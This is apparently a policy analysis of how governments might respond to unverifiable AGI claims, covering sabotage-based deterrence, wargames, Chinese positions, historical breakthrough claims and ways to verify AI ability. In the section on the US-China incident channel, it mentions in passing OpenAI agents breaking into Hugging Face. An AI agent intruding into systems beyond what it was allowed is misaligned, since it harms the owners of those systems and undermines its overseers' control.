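If delay only slightly reduces the share of the loss a rival can avert, from 50% to 40%, waiting is the best choice. If the share falls to 20%, acting now is better. A rival that believes AI is about to improve itself very quickly will therefore think it must act now, and that belief could be as dangerous as the AGI claim.

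### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of preventive action could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on the ten-part definition of AGI, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the Meta executive who warned in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving.

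"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no major power would accept a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dictate terms to everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other countries would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and because every country would expect this, none would start one.

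The threatened attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and get into its staff's phones.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage training runs, so that the finished model is disappointing.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy those buildings.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his coauthors hope governments would rarely need to go beyond cyberattacks. They want each side to tell the other in advance what it would do at each step, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want data centers to be built away from cities, with an understanding that nobody will fortify them. They estimate that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and attackers could sabotage it during construction.

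Critics such as David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, object that a rival may not see when a project has become dangerous. A missile test is visible from space, but the point at which AI can do AI research without human help might be visible only in a company's internal records. By the time a foreign government noticed, it might be too late to respond.

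Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI companies are easy to spy on. They write that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. They add that a country able to threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, so it needn't rely on spies alone. In future, AI systems might inspect a project's code and report whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

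This is a reasonable answer to the lack of access, though the AI inspectors are speculative. It does less to resolve the disagreement over what counts as AGI. Spies who had read every message at OpenAI in September 2026 would probably have found that its staff, like outsiders, disagreed about whether Astra was AGI.

According to the paper, a state can expect an attack on its project if any rival *believes* the project poses an unacceptable risk. This solves part of the visibility problem, because the rival doesn't have to identify an exact threshold, but it makes false claims much more dangerous. A company that exaggerated its progress to raise money could bring sabotage on its country. A foreign government that agreed with the paper and took Wang's own November warning literally would have had a reason to act.

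Secret sabotage is tempting even when an AGI claim is doubtful, because it takes few resources. If damaging a training run used only 2 units of resources and prevented a tenth of a 100-unit loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the claim had more than a 20% chance of being true. Large training runs also fail unpredictably on their own, which makes sabotage hard to detect. For the same reason, engineers whose training run failed a week after their government announced AGI might blame a foreign power for an ordinary bug.

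RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic about where this leads. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the model both sides sabotage each other, whereas Hendrycks and his coauthors hope the threat of sabotage will be enough. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike makes the situation less stable. The model shows that mutual sabotage would be rational given the assumed payoffs, but it can't show how likely it is.

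### How players have behaved

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. Unlike in RAND's exercises on AGI crises, people play the rival governments and companies, usually in four teams. In 2024, its developers published a study based on 43 games played over four years.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game, a race usually developed between the technology companies, which emphasized safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying world-transforming AI. The game's developers had become more worried about this over time. They also noticed that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. In terms of the threshold rule, players gave up a lot to avert a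 small share of the loss.

The study is better evidence of how rivals interact than an exercise in which everyone is on the same side. But it relies on what the people running the games observed, and players who attack a data center in a game don't have to answer for real casualties. The game is also about racing toward powerful AI, so the players already know that the technology works. A government that couldn't verify an AGI claim wouldn't know that, and might be more hesitant.

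RAND has its own scenario on a related subject, Cyber Surprise. It has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, and Girven listed a report on Cyber Surprise as forthcoming. RAND doesn't seem to have published its findings yet, so the exercise can't show how officials would respond.

### Is the wait for AGI more dangerous than AGI?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, so they assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks quick, visible progress to AGI might be safer than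 a long wait. AGI could also help prevent wars by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies that are racing have less time for safety tests and security. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor did. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

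An AGI claim that outsiders can't check combines the dangers they describe. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. A closed system would bring the same rapid progress, but outsiders couldn't see those signs. The claimant might be past the uncertain period before AGI, but everybody else would remain in it until they had good evidence.

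Kreps admits that a country that opened up while its rival kept secrets could put itself at a disadvantage. Her hope that AGI would reduce misunderstanding also requires rivals to trust its predictions. If an American system predicted that an American deployment would be harmless, Chinese officials would consider who had built the system before trusting the prediction. She may still be right that more openness would help, but that doesn't show that going faster would help too. Brundage's argument depends less on how much rivals can see, because rushed testing would be dangerous even if every government had perfect information.

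### What China has said

The Chinese government doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it believes the American AGI claims of autumn 2026. Its foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering", but that was about the danger of AI and the case for slowing down, and it doesn't show what Chinese officials think Astra can do. A government might call the warnings fearmongering because it considered them absurd, or because it took them seriously and wanted time to catch up.

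China's published plans put more emphasis on using AI than on reaching AGI first. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across 90% of the economy's target areas by 2030. If Chinese leaders really think widespread use matters more than being first, they would expect to lose less from an American breakthrough and have less reason to attack. But published plans are public statements that may not reflect what leaders believe, and a secret AGI program wouldn't appear in them.

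Some prominent Chinese scientists worry about AI that humans can't control. In July 2025, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in Shanghai in calling for international limits that countries could verify. They did so more than a year before the September claims, so their statement doesn't show how Chinese scholars judged those claims.

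Americans can also read more into Chinese statements than they contain. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. It then treats the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. A country can want to lead international rule-making without planning to dominate a rival, although it may want both. Interpretations like this can reach lawmakers quickly, since CSIS ran a cybersecurity exercise with members of two congressional committees the same month.

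### The dialogue and the incident channel

The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could help with some of these problems. The next exchange was due by November, but neither government seems to have confirmed publicly that it took place. They may have met privately, or the meeting may have been delayed. American and Chinese officials had already tried to start a regular dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round under the Biden administration.

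Fearon's argument suggests that the channel would be a poor way to find out whether somebody has AGI, since each side could say whatever suited it. It could be much more useful when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead. American officials would have wanted to explain that it was an accident, and Chinese officials would have wanted help stopping it. The Chinese might still have suspected an attack, but technical details that let them find and block the agents would have been useful either way.

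A channel also has to work during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders may refuse to talk because they want to show anger, or because they think a reliable hotline would encourage Americans to take more risks. They could also refuse during an AGI incident, when a quick answer would be especially important.

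### If China made the claim

Suppose the Chinese government announced that a state laboratory had built AGI, but published nothing that American scientists could test. Some U.S. officials would recall that investors had misread DeepSeek's cost figure and would advise patience. Others would say that Americans had underestimated Chinese AI before. American companies would have a reason to treat the claim as plausible, because they could use it to ask for money and lighter regulation. Officials who had promised that export controls would keep China behind would have a reason to doubt it.

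American intelligence agencies might know something useful, such as how many advanced chips the laboratory had. That could show the claim was implausible but probably couldn't confirm it, because a laboratory with plenty of chips could still fail to build AGI.

China could convince doubters by releasing the model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1. But a government that believed its model gave it a decisive military advantage would be very unlikely to release it, so China would be least willing to prove the claim that would worry Washington most.

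American doubt would make a major attack less likely, but a government that gave the claim a 10% chance of being true could still increase its spying, tighten export controls and push its own companies to go faster, because these steps are much less risky than war. Two officials with the same doubts could disagree about how far to go if, like the players Predd and colleagues observed, they disagreed about first-mover advantage. Beijing would see this activity. If its claim was true, it might conclude that the Americans believed the claim and were preparing to attack, even while they were telling reporters it was a bluff.

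### Countries that can neither check nor match the claim

Most governments have no domestic frontier AI developer and few people who could evaluate a foreign one. They would probably rely on an ally's judgment, but the ally would have its own interests. In 2003 Britain accepted the American case for war in Iraq, while France and Germany, which had their own intelligence services, opposed it. A country with no independent source of information about AI would find it harder to reject an ally's judgment.

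Some of these countries still have bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Either government could ask for information about a claimed system in return for continued supplies. Taiwan is also in the most danger, because a rival could try to slow an American AI program by cutting off the supply of Taiwanese chips.

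Countries that host foreign data centers could also become targets. American companies, for example, have planned large data centers in the United Arab Emirates. If a company used one of these centers to train or run a system it called AGI, a rival might sabotage the system there, even though the host government hadn't made the claim and couldn't check it.

A nuclear-armed country would be in a stronger position than most if Fearon is right that AGI won't make its weapons useless. Pakistan, for instance, could lag far behind in AI and still deter an invasion. Countries without nuclear weapons or a dependable ally would have less protection, and an AGI claim might give some of them a new reason to want nuclear weapons, even if the claim later turned out to be false.

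## What happened after earlier breakthrough claims that nobody could check?

No government has yet had to decide whether to act against a rival state that says it has AGI. But governments have faced other announcements of technical breakthroughs that they couldn't check at first. Five are documented well enough to compare what the claimant said, what outsiders could see, who reacted before the truth was known, what settled the matter and how long that took.

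The five famous cases can show how a reaction came about, but not how often governments overreact, because they are not a fair sample. Historians write much more about claims that caused an uproar than about claims that people ignored or quickly confirmed. Someone could pick other cases to argue that governments are too skeptical. The Wright brothers, for example, flew in 1903 and offered their airplane to the US War Department in 1905. The department turned them down, and many Europeans doubted them until Wilbur Wright flew in public in France in 1908.

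### Soviet missiles, 1957–1961

On 26 August 1957 TASS, the official Soviet news agency, announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear weapon to another continent. *Pravda* published the statement, *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), the next day. Three days after the news broke, the US Army secretary, Wilber Brucker, told reporters he doubted that the Soviet Union had an ICBM ready for immediate use. He also called his own army's Jupiter missile "a spectacular success", according to Papers Past's *Spectacular Success*, a news report from the time. German scientists who had been forced to work on Soviet missiles after the war had no doubt that the test had succeeded, according to Papers Past's *German Report On Russia's Missile*.

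American intelligence analysts had more evidence than the public did. They had noticed activity at a new Soviet test range, and according to a report in the CIA's files, Soviet statements of this kind had generally been based on real performance. On 4 October, 39 days after the announcement, a version of the same rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch proved that the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket, but it didn't show that the rocket could hit a city or that any were ready to fire, so Brucker's narrower doubt was reasonable. The first Soviet ICBM didn't go on combat duty until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

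The second claim was much harder to check. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and he bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His son later asked why he exaggerated, and Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

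*Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes a June 1959 paper in which the agency's analysts accepted as fact the Soviet Union's boast that it was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had told the truth about its missile test in 1957, which probably made the later boast easier to believe.

In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies approved a forecast of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have. The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies about the later years and gave its own figures. Analysts later worked out the true numbers.

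| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts had seen that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was enormous, and its supercooled fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller one that was easier to handle.

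Some evidence suggested the forecast was wrong. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile research branch, used American experience to estimate that a force of about 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers. His analysts found no trace of such an effort. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range.

The Air Force replied that the spies must be missing the evidence. This was hard to refute, because American U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. In the next forecast, in August 1960, the Air Force raised its figure for mid-1963 to 700, while the CIA's director chose 400 and the Army and Navy chose 200. Parkinson and Potter think the forecast's 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force stood to gain new missiles and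 bombers if the Soviet threat looked large. The Army and Navy came closer to the truth, but they also had a reason to prefer a low number, because they were competing with the Air Force for money.

The administration also damaged its credibility by changing how it measured the threat. Until January 1960 it told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build. It then switched to how many they would probably build, and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap. The new measure was more sensible, but Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". AI companies that revise their definition of AGI invite the same suspicion, even when they have a good reason.

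An attempt to check the Soviet claim about its missiles caused a diplomatic crisis. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later. The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended, and the CIA's missile analysts saw no prospect of a breakthrough.

Within months, US intelligence agencies had new kinds of evidence. An American satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the following summer satellite pictures were clear enough to identify two ICBM complexes. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. On 21 September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.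 They also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961), a range that included the true number. The Air Force still dissented and put the current number at about 50.

It took 31 months to expose Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles. Further analysis of the old evidence mostly gave US intelligence agencies more to argue about. They came close to agreement only when they could photograph the places where the missiles should have been.

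### What the United States did in the meantime

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In October he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war in the early 1960s". The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that the Eisenhower administration had some evidence against this but couldn't publish it without revealing how it spied. So voters had to choose between two politicians' accounts of secret information.

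Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles in March 1961, six months before the agencies corrected their estimate. His *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) requested ten more Polaris submarines, which fire nuclear missiles from underwater, and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. He called this "an insurance philosophy" and admitted that the country might never need the extra capacity.

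Kennedy didn't cancel the US missile buildup after intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers. Two days later, on 23 September 1961 according to the National Security Archive, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, drafted a plan to increase the number of ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 that year to 1,887 in 1967. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara still credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 launchers, more than the agencies' new estimate. His plan would give the United States 363 land-based ICBMs by mid-1963, about four times as many as the Soviet Union turned out to have.

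The missile gap can't explain the whole build-up, though it made a large one easier to justify. McNamara also wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and still hit a long list of targets, and he argued that how well each side protected its missiles mattered more than how many it had. The Polaris and Minuteman programs had already begun under Eisenhower.

The *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of the advisers who reviewed the plan thought it went beyond what they could justify on military grounds, especially given the new intelligence. They worried that the Soviet Union might build more missiles in response. They also expected trouble with the American public, which had come to believe that safety required ever more missiles.

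The government slowed production but kept adding to the force. It had more than 850 land-based ICBMs when Time published *Defense More for Less*. McNamara kept the planned Minuteman force at 1,000 in a November 1965 draft, transcribed as *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*. The Air Force had wanted more than twice that many, so the better intelligence may have helped him hold the number down.

In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, exposed the bluff by announcing publicly that the United States was far ahead. Historians often count Khrushchev's exposed weakness among his reasons for secretly sending missiles to Cuba the following year. Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, treat the episode as a Soviet attempt to deceive the West. As deception it worked for a while, but it also helped to give the Soviet Union a much stronger opponent.

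### North Korea's hydrogen bomb

On 6 January 2016, North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb uses an ordinary atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

Foreign scientists couldn't inspect the device, but seismic stations around the world detected the explosion within minutes. The US Geological Survey measured a magnitude of 5.1, about the same as North Korea's previous test in 2013. Most early estimates put the explosion at around 10 kilotons or less, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. The White House said the same day that the first data didn't fit a successful hydrogen bomb test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also doubted the claim, but he was more worried that North Korea had carried out another test at all.

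The UN Security Council took much the same view. On 2 March, eight weeks after the test, it unanimously adopted Resolution 2270, which required countries to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea and restricted its mineral exports. Earlier resolutions had already banned the country from testing any nuclear device, so the council didn't have to decide what kind of bomb it was. A North Korean rocket launch in February also added to the pressure for sanctions.

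In this case governments acted on the part of the claim that nobody disputed, that North Korea had tested a nuclear device. The sanctions would have been just as justified if the hydrogen bomb claim had been false. The council later tightened them because North Korea kept testing.

The public still doesn't know what kind of bomb North Korea tested in January 2016, when it claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb. It may have been an ordinary atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb that partly failed, or a "boosted" bomb, which uses a little fusion to strengthen an atomic explosion. In September 2017, North Korea set off an explosion at least ten times larger, and most experts accepted that it now had a hydrogen bomb or something close to it. The later test doesn't show that the first claim was true, but anyone who had dismissed that claim as only a bluff would have badly misjudged where the program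 was heading.

### Cold fusion

Two chemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced at a University of Utah press conference on 23 March 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, and said this produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap energy.

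Other scientists had no paper to read on the day of the cold fusion press conference, and many tried to copy the experiment from press reports and faxed drafts. Without waiting for their results, Utah's legislature met in special session and voted $5 million for research in the field on 7 April, 15 days after the press conference.

The first replication attempts gave conflicting results. On 10 April researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, particles that fusion should produce, but they withdrew the result within days because their detector had been reacting to heat. A group at Texas A&M reported extra heat. When other laboratories found nothing, supporters suggested that they had used the wrong palladium or hadn't waited long enough. This is another example of the experimenter's regress, in which each side judges an experiment by whether it produced the answer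 they expected.

Physicists could still judge the claim because they already knew what fusion produces. If ordinary fusion had produced the heat that Pons and Fleischmann reported, the neutrons would have killed anyone standing near the jar. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May, researchers from Caltech and elsewhere reported failed replications and pointed out errors in the original work, and most physicists stopped taking the claim seriously. In November a panel appointed by the Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special research program. Its co-chairman, John Huizenga, described the episode in *Cold Fusion: The Scientific Fiasco of the Century* (1992).

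Utah's lawmakers were careful to make most of the money depend on scientific confirmation. But a state council decided whether that condition had been met, and it released the money that summer, after the Baltimore meeting. The resulting National Cold Fusion Institute closed in 1991. A condition like this protects the public only if the people who apply it are willing to say no, and Utah's officials badly wanted the discovery to be real.

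Some backers continued their support for longer. The Japanese government spent about $20 million on related research between 1992 and 1997, and a Toyota-supported laboratory in France continued the work until 1998.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a plan rather than a finished breakthrough. In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japanese researchers described computers that would reason with large stores of knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. The trade ministry started the ten-year project the next year.

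The Japanese published their plans and welcomed visitors, but foreigners couldn't tell whether the plans would work. Japan had recently overtaken American companies in memory chips, so many people thought it could do the same in AI. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that they might lose their lead in computing.

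Other countries responded within about three years. Britain started the Alvey Programme in 1983, with some £350 million from government and industry, and the European Community started a larger program, ESPRIT, in 1984. American companies formed a joint research firm, and Congress relaxed the antitrust rules for such ventures. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing program in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes a program that had its own military and scientific aims and whose supporters found it useful to cite Japan in Washington.

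By 1992 the Japanese project had cost about $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, but no machine that could understand ordinary conversation. Commercial computers had meanwhile become so fast that there was little demand for the specialized ones. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

The foreign programs didn't stop when the Japanese one disappointed people. DARPA had already moved much of its money from AI toward faster computers in the late 1980s, and ESPRIT continued until the late 1990s. The work was useful whether or not Japan succeeded, but the programs also show how people who want research money at home can use a promise from abroad.

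### Google's quantum supremacy

In October 2019 Google announced in *Nature* that its Sycamore chip had achieved "quantum supremacy", meaning that it had done something no ordinary computer could do in a reasonable time. The chip had 53 qubits, the quantum version of bits. It ran a random series of operations and produced strings of ones and zeros, some of which should appear more often than others. Google said Sycamore had produced a million of these strings in about 200 seconds, and that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years.

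Google published its data, but outsiders couldn't directly check the hardest results because they would have had to calculate how likely each string was, which Google said would take thousands of years. Google instead tested the chip on easier versions of the problem and inferred from these how well the chip had done on the hard one.

IBM, which was also building quantum computers, objected two days before the paper appeared. A full description of 53 qubits requires 2⁵³ numbers, or about 9 quadrillion. At eight bytes each, they take up about 72 petabytes, too much for the working memory of the Summit supercomputer. IBM's researchers pointed out that the numbers would fit on Summit's disks, and estimated that it could finish the simulation in two and a half days. They didn't run the simulation, so for a while outsiders had to choose between two companies' estimates, which differed by a factor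 of more than a million.

Better methods later eliminated the advantage. In 2022 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang reported doing the sampling task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. In 2024 another Chinese team used 1,432 of them and finished about seven times faster than Sycamore. Improved simulations also let researchers check Google's samples directly, and they found roughly the quality Google had estimated. Google's account of what the chip did was therefore accurate, although its claim about ordinary computers was wrong.

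No government seems to have started a costly program because of the announcement. The United States and the European Union had begun large quantum research programs in 2018, and the task Sycamore performed had almost no practical use. Google had also written in its paper that it expected ordinary computers to improve. It has since repeated the experiment with larger chips that are harder to simulate.

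### How far the cases apply to AGI

In four of the five cases, governments acted before the claim was verified. They acted fastest when the cost was small, as in Utah, or when they could act on something already proven, as the Security Council did. The American missile build-up was far more expensive, but officials could present it as insurance, which seems worth buying even if the danger is unlikely.

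The responses also tended to outlast the claims. The missile and computing programs had other justifications, and by the time the original claims failed, the programs had contractors, staff and political supporters. Utah's institute closed fairly soon because it had no purpose except cold fusion. If governments respond to an AGI claim by building power stations or weapons, they will probably keep them even if the claim is false, though keeping a power station may be harmless.

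AGI would be harder to verify than most of these claims. A nuclear test sends out seismic waves whether or not the government wants them measured. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, and everybody agreed on what a launcher was. Cold fusion had an agreed test, because physicists knew how much radiation to expect. But a data center running AGI looks from above like one running an ordinary chatbot, and experts who get inside will still disagree about which test to use.

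The dispute over Google's quantum processor, Sycamore, is the closest parallel in that respect. People accepted fairly early that Sycamore worked, but argued about what to compare it with. Still, both sides agreed on the task and on what would prove Google wrong. DeepSeek's cost claim, which alarmed investors in 2025, was similar in that anyone could examine the model but outsiders could not check the cost.

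AI also changes faster than missile forces did. The United States could be mistaken about Soviet missiles for 31 months because each new launch site took a long time to build. A company that announces AGI may replace the system several times in that time, so the original claim may no longer matter much by the time experts settle it.

| Claim | What outsiders could see | Who acted before it was settled | What settled it | Time taken |
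|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBM test, 1957 | A short announcement; activity at a test range | Officials and scientists took sides in public | Sputnik confirmed the rocket's power | 39 days |
| Soviet mass production of ICBMs, 1959 | Missile tests, but almost no launch sites | Kennedy expanded American missile programs | Satellite photographs and a spy | 31 months |
| North Korean hydrogen bomb, 2016 | Seismic waves | The UN Security Council imposed sanctions | The waves proved an explosion; the bomb's design is still uncertain | Minutes for the explosion |
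| Cold fusion, 1989 | Press reports, then a short paper | Utah voted $5 million | Failed replications and missing neutrons | About 6 weeks for most physicists; 8 months for the official panel |
| Fifth Generation computers, 1981 | Published plans and open laboratories | Britain, the European Community and the United States funded rival programs | The project ended without meeting its main aims | About 10 years |
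| Quantum supremacy, 2019 | The paper and data, but no direct check of the hardest results | IBM disputed it; no major government response is known | Better methods on ordinary computers | 3 to 5 years |

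## What could settle the claim, and how long would it take?

Researchers took years to settle Google's quantum claim but only a day to settle a much more famous mathematical one. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer code. The next day, the communities that maintain its programming language certified that the proof was correct.

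The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Few people expected a proof soon. Forecasters on Metaculus had put it around 2035, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and five weeks before the announcement the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050".

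Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. Lean has a shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, which already contained a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean, which Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

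1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a quietly altered one?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

To check the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers read Mathlib's definitions by hand, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version. Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels then accepted the proof. A bug in one independent kernel is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. One of the independent kernels took about 28 minutes and another about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*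 (2026).

A few of the longest runs were still going on 22 November, but no check had rejected the proof. Mint (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in it. They published their statement on Saturday 21 November, so checkers had accepted the proof before Elon Musk and Alexandr Wang posted about superintelligence that Sunday.

Some reports still described the problem as open. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. But unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute considers a prize only after a proof has been published, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The delay comes from these rules and doesn't mean anyone has found a mistake. The institute also hasn't decided whether a proof that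 relied so heavily on AI can win.

### What the checkers left open

The checkers showed that the proof is correct, but they couldn't explain it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself hasn't mastered all the mathematics in it, and that Oxford's James Maynard called the result "slightly unsatisfying" for related reasons. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has since compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a percent of the original length, which may make it easier to understand.

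The checkers also didn't establish how much of the work Claude did, since a kernel accepts a correct proof whoever wrote it. Alpöge says he guided the project to a promising approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He also credits Claude with a central idea for building the argument. But he used an unreleased version of the model, and outsiders would need the full record of their exchanges to confirm his account. Anyone who wants to use the proof as evidence of AGI needs that record, even though mathematicians can do without it.

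Such a quick verdict was possible partly because mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the problem beforehand, so Alpöge couldn't choose a version that suited his result. The other reason was that checking was far easier than discovery. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than a century and a half, and Alpöge's timeline for the final stage runs from 6 October to 16 November, while some of the kernels checked the result in minutes.

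Proofs in ordinary prose take longer to check. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Refuting a proof can take much less reading than confirming it, because a single gap on one page can invalidate the whole proof.

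An AGI claim has the same imbalance but no agreed statement like Mathlib's. Nobody can break general ability into steps and check them all, because there is no complete list of the tasks it should cover. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### From public use to long trials

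No single test would settle the claim, so outsiders would have to combine several weaker ones. The table lists them roughly in order of the access they require. The times are estimates, except the range for inspection, which comes from arrangements OpenAI has already made.

| Check | Access required | What it could show | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | An ordinary account | Basic failures | Hours to weeks |
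| Independent benchmarks | The model, with known settings | Whether published scores hold up | Days to weeks |
| New held-out tasks | The same, plus secrecy for the questions | Whether ability extends beyond familiar tests | Weeks to months |
| Long trials in real work | A stable version and willing employers | Whether it can do whole jobs unaided | Several months to over a year |
| Inspection inside the company | Staff, training data and internal models | Memorized answers, human help and failed runs | Three weeks to four months |
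| Government testing | Unreleased models, sometimes with classified questions | Specific dangerous abilities | Weeks to months |

Public use is a good way to refute an exaggerated claim, because millions of people will try things that no professional tester would think of. If the system repeatedly fails at something nearly every adult can do, it isn't AGI by any definition that requires that ability. But a month without such a failure wouldn't confirm the claim, since most people ask for help with a fairly narrow range of tasks.

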